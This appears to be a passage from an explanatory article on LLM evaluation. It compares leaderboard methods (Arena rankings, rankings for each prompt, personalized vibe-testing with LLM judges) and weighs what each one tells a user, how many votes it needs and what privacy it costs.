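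This pattern could be real, but group size might also explain part of it. Each of the ten tasks has thousands of votes, while most of the 116 languages have far fewer. Small groups give wide gaps even when everyone has the same tastes. Their rankings also fit better, because Moondra and colleagues measure the fit on the same votes they used to build each ranking. The random groups are a fair comparison only if they were as small as the language groups. The researchers also observe that opinions within a language family seem more varied the more voters it has, which we would expect if small groups looked united only because they had so few votes.

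A more convincing test would assign each new vote to a ranking in advance, based on its language and task, and compare that ranking's prediction with the pooled ranking's. Khalaf and colleagues' test comes closer to this.

A user would also need to know which ranking in the portfolio to follow. At the 65% threshold, the greedy method selected five rankings, for Thai, creative prompts in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian. They cover most English votes, but only because we can see afterwards which of the five matched each vote. Somebody who writes in English has no reason to choose one over another.

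#### From rankings to models

Moondra and colleagues also choose small sets of models. They estimate whether each voter would like a given model at least as much as the one they voted for. To do this, they give more weight to the rankings that fit the voter's single vote between two models, then use those rankings to predict the voter's opinion of all 52.

The researchers report that six models chosen with the optimization method's rankings cover 39% of votes, compared with 21% for the top six in the pooled ranking. However, they don't seem to have measured coverage the same way for both figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in both lists, but alone it covers 16% of votes in one and 11% in the other. Part of the improvement may therefore come from this difference in measurement.

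### A result for one prompt or one person

A leaderboard doesn't have to be a fixed page. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method that Frick and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses Arena's votes to calculate a separate ranking for each prompt, as Haghtalab and colleagues describe it. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but lets each model's strength depend on the prompt *x*:

P(i beats j on x) = 1/(1 + exp(-(b_i(x) - b_j(x))))

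This could be a large improvement for someone whose tasks vary, because they could use it to choose the right model for each task. They could also average the rankings over their own recent prompts to find one model for all their work.

The method helps less when people disagree about the same answers because, like AutoEval, it treats two people alike if they type the same words. The wording might contain some clues about a person's taste. Gârbacea and colleagues tried to show this by predicting rankings from topic and style. But the method can't use a preference that the prompt doesn't reveal.

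#### How people test models for themselves

Some users already evaluate models themselves. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied "vibe-testing", the informal practice of trying a model on one's own tasks and judging how well it does. They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical users. Of these, 82% had done this, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted their way of working.

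Itzhak and colleagues then automated the practice for programming tasks. They wrote descriptions of four imaginary users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. A language model rewrote standard programming problems the way each user might phrase them. Other language models judged pairs of answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passed the problem's automatic tests, it won. Otherwise the judges compared the answers on qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by what that user cared about.

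The table shows how often the first model in each of four pairs won on 100 problems, with the original prompts and with the personalized ones.

| Pair of models | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B | 3% → 77% | 1% → 55% | 8% → 43% | 91% → 58% |
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o | 9% → 94% | 16% → 77% | 63% → 97% | 88% → 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro against Gemma 3 4B | 48% → 93% | 53% → 90% | 48% → 97% | 66% → 70% |
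| Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-14B | 54% → 54% | 62% → 67% | 53% → 62% | 38% → 54% |

Personalized prompts clearly changed the winner in five of the 16 cases: the beginner and the intermediate learner in both GPT-5.1 pairs, and the advanced developer in the Qwen pair. In two more, an almost even contest became an easy win for Gemini 3 Pro. Neutral rewording, which added nothing about the user, never moved a win rate by more than 8 percentage points. So the changes came from what the personalized prompts said about the user, or from their extra length and detail.

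The personalized prompts also made the four users agree more. The first model in each pair is the larger or newer one, which we would expect to be more capable. It won more than half the time in eight of the 16 cases with the original prompts, and in 15 with the personalized prompts.

Itzhak and colleagues found a possible reason when they read the answers. GPT-5.1 tends to give short solutions by default, while GPT-OSS-20B explains things at length like a tutor. The beginner prefers GPT-OSS-20B when the prompt doesn't specify this kind of help, but GPT-5.1 can also provide it when the prompt does. Some of the apparent preference for a lower-ranked model may therefore be a preference for its default style, which the stronger model can match when given a fuller prompt.

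#### Why the judges are a problem

No real users took part in these comparisons. GPT-5.1 wrote the personalized prompts in the main test and was also one of the judges in the two matchups where it competed. GPT-OSS-20B was likewise one of the judges in its own matchup. The pattern was mostly similar when Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts, so favouritism in the rewriting is a less likely explanation, but this doesn't show whether the judges were fair.

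Six graduate students checked a small sample of the language models' judgments. They agreed with the models 89% of the time on original prompts. Agreement was lower on personalized prompts, but that result was inconclusive, with only eight comparisons. The evidence is therefore weakest for the judgments that changed the winner. Single programming problems with automatic tests are also very different from most of what people ask a chatbot.

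### What a single user learns, and at what cost

| Method | What a user learns | Votes it needs | Information about people | Who chooses the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locally stable list | A shortlist that includes the favourite of every large group | A median of 5 to 24 per person in simulations | Which votes came from the same person | Nobody |
| Robust lottery | A set of models that together limit the worst result for any listed group | Enough for each pair of models in every group | Each voter's group | The publisher |
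| Portfolio of rankings | Several rankings, but not which one to follow | Existing votes | Language and topic of each prompt | The publisher |
| Ranking for each prompt | Which model is likely to do best on that prompt | Existing votes | The text of the prompts | Nobody |
| Personalized test | Which model suits their own tasks and standards | None from other people | The user's prompts and a description of the user | Nobody |

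The number of votes needed is small by Arena's standards. If 39,080 people cast about 24 votes each, the total would be a little under a million, or about 1% of the 82 million that Arena had collected by June 2026. It would be harder to get the same people to keep voting on pairs chosen for them, and to do so again as new models arrive.

The methods also differ in how much they reveal about voters. A locally stable list needs a code that links each person's votes, but not their age, job or name. A robust lottery needs a record of each voter's group, which is harmless if voters are grouped by prompt language but more sensitive if they are grouped by ethnicity or politics. The risk is greatest in small groups, where anyone who knew that a particular person had taken part might be able to identify their votes. Even without group labels, prompts can reveal personal information, because people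 include details of their health, work and families. Someone who tests models by hand shares those details only with the companies whose models they try, but an automated test like Itzhak and colleagues' also sends them to the models that rewrite the prompts and judge the answers.

Methods that need no predefined groups can represent tastes that don't line up with age or language, such as a dislike of long answers. They still can't represent very small groups. A taste that 1% of users share is guaranteed a place on a locally stable list only once the list has 101 models.

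Contributing to a stable list takes a voter almost as much effort as finding their own favourite. At ten blind comparisons per pair, a voter can compare three models in 30 votes, and the stacking method already requires 24 from the typical participant. The list would mainly benefit people who never vote. They would get a better shortlist from other people's work but would still have to find out which model on it suits them.
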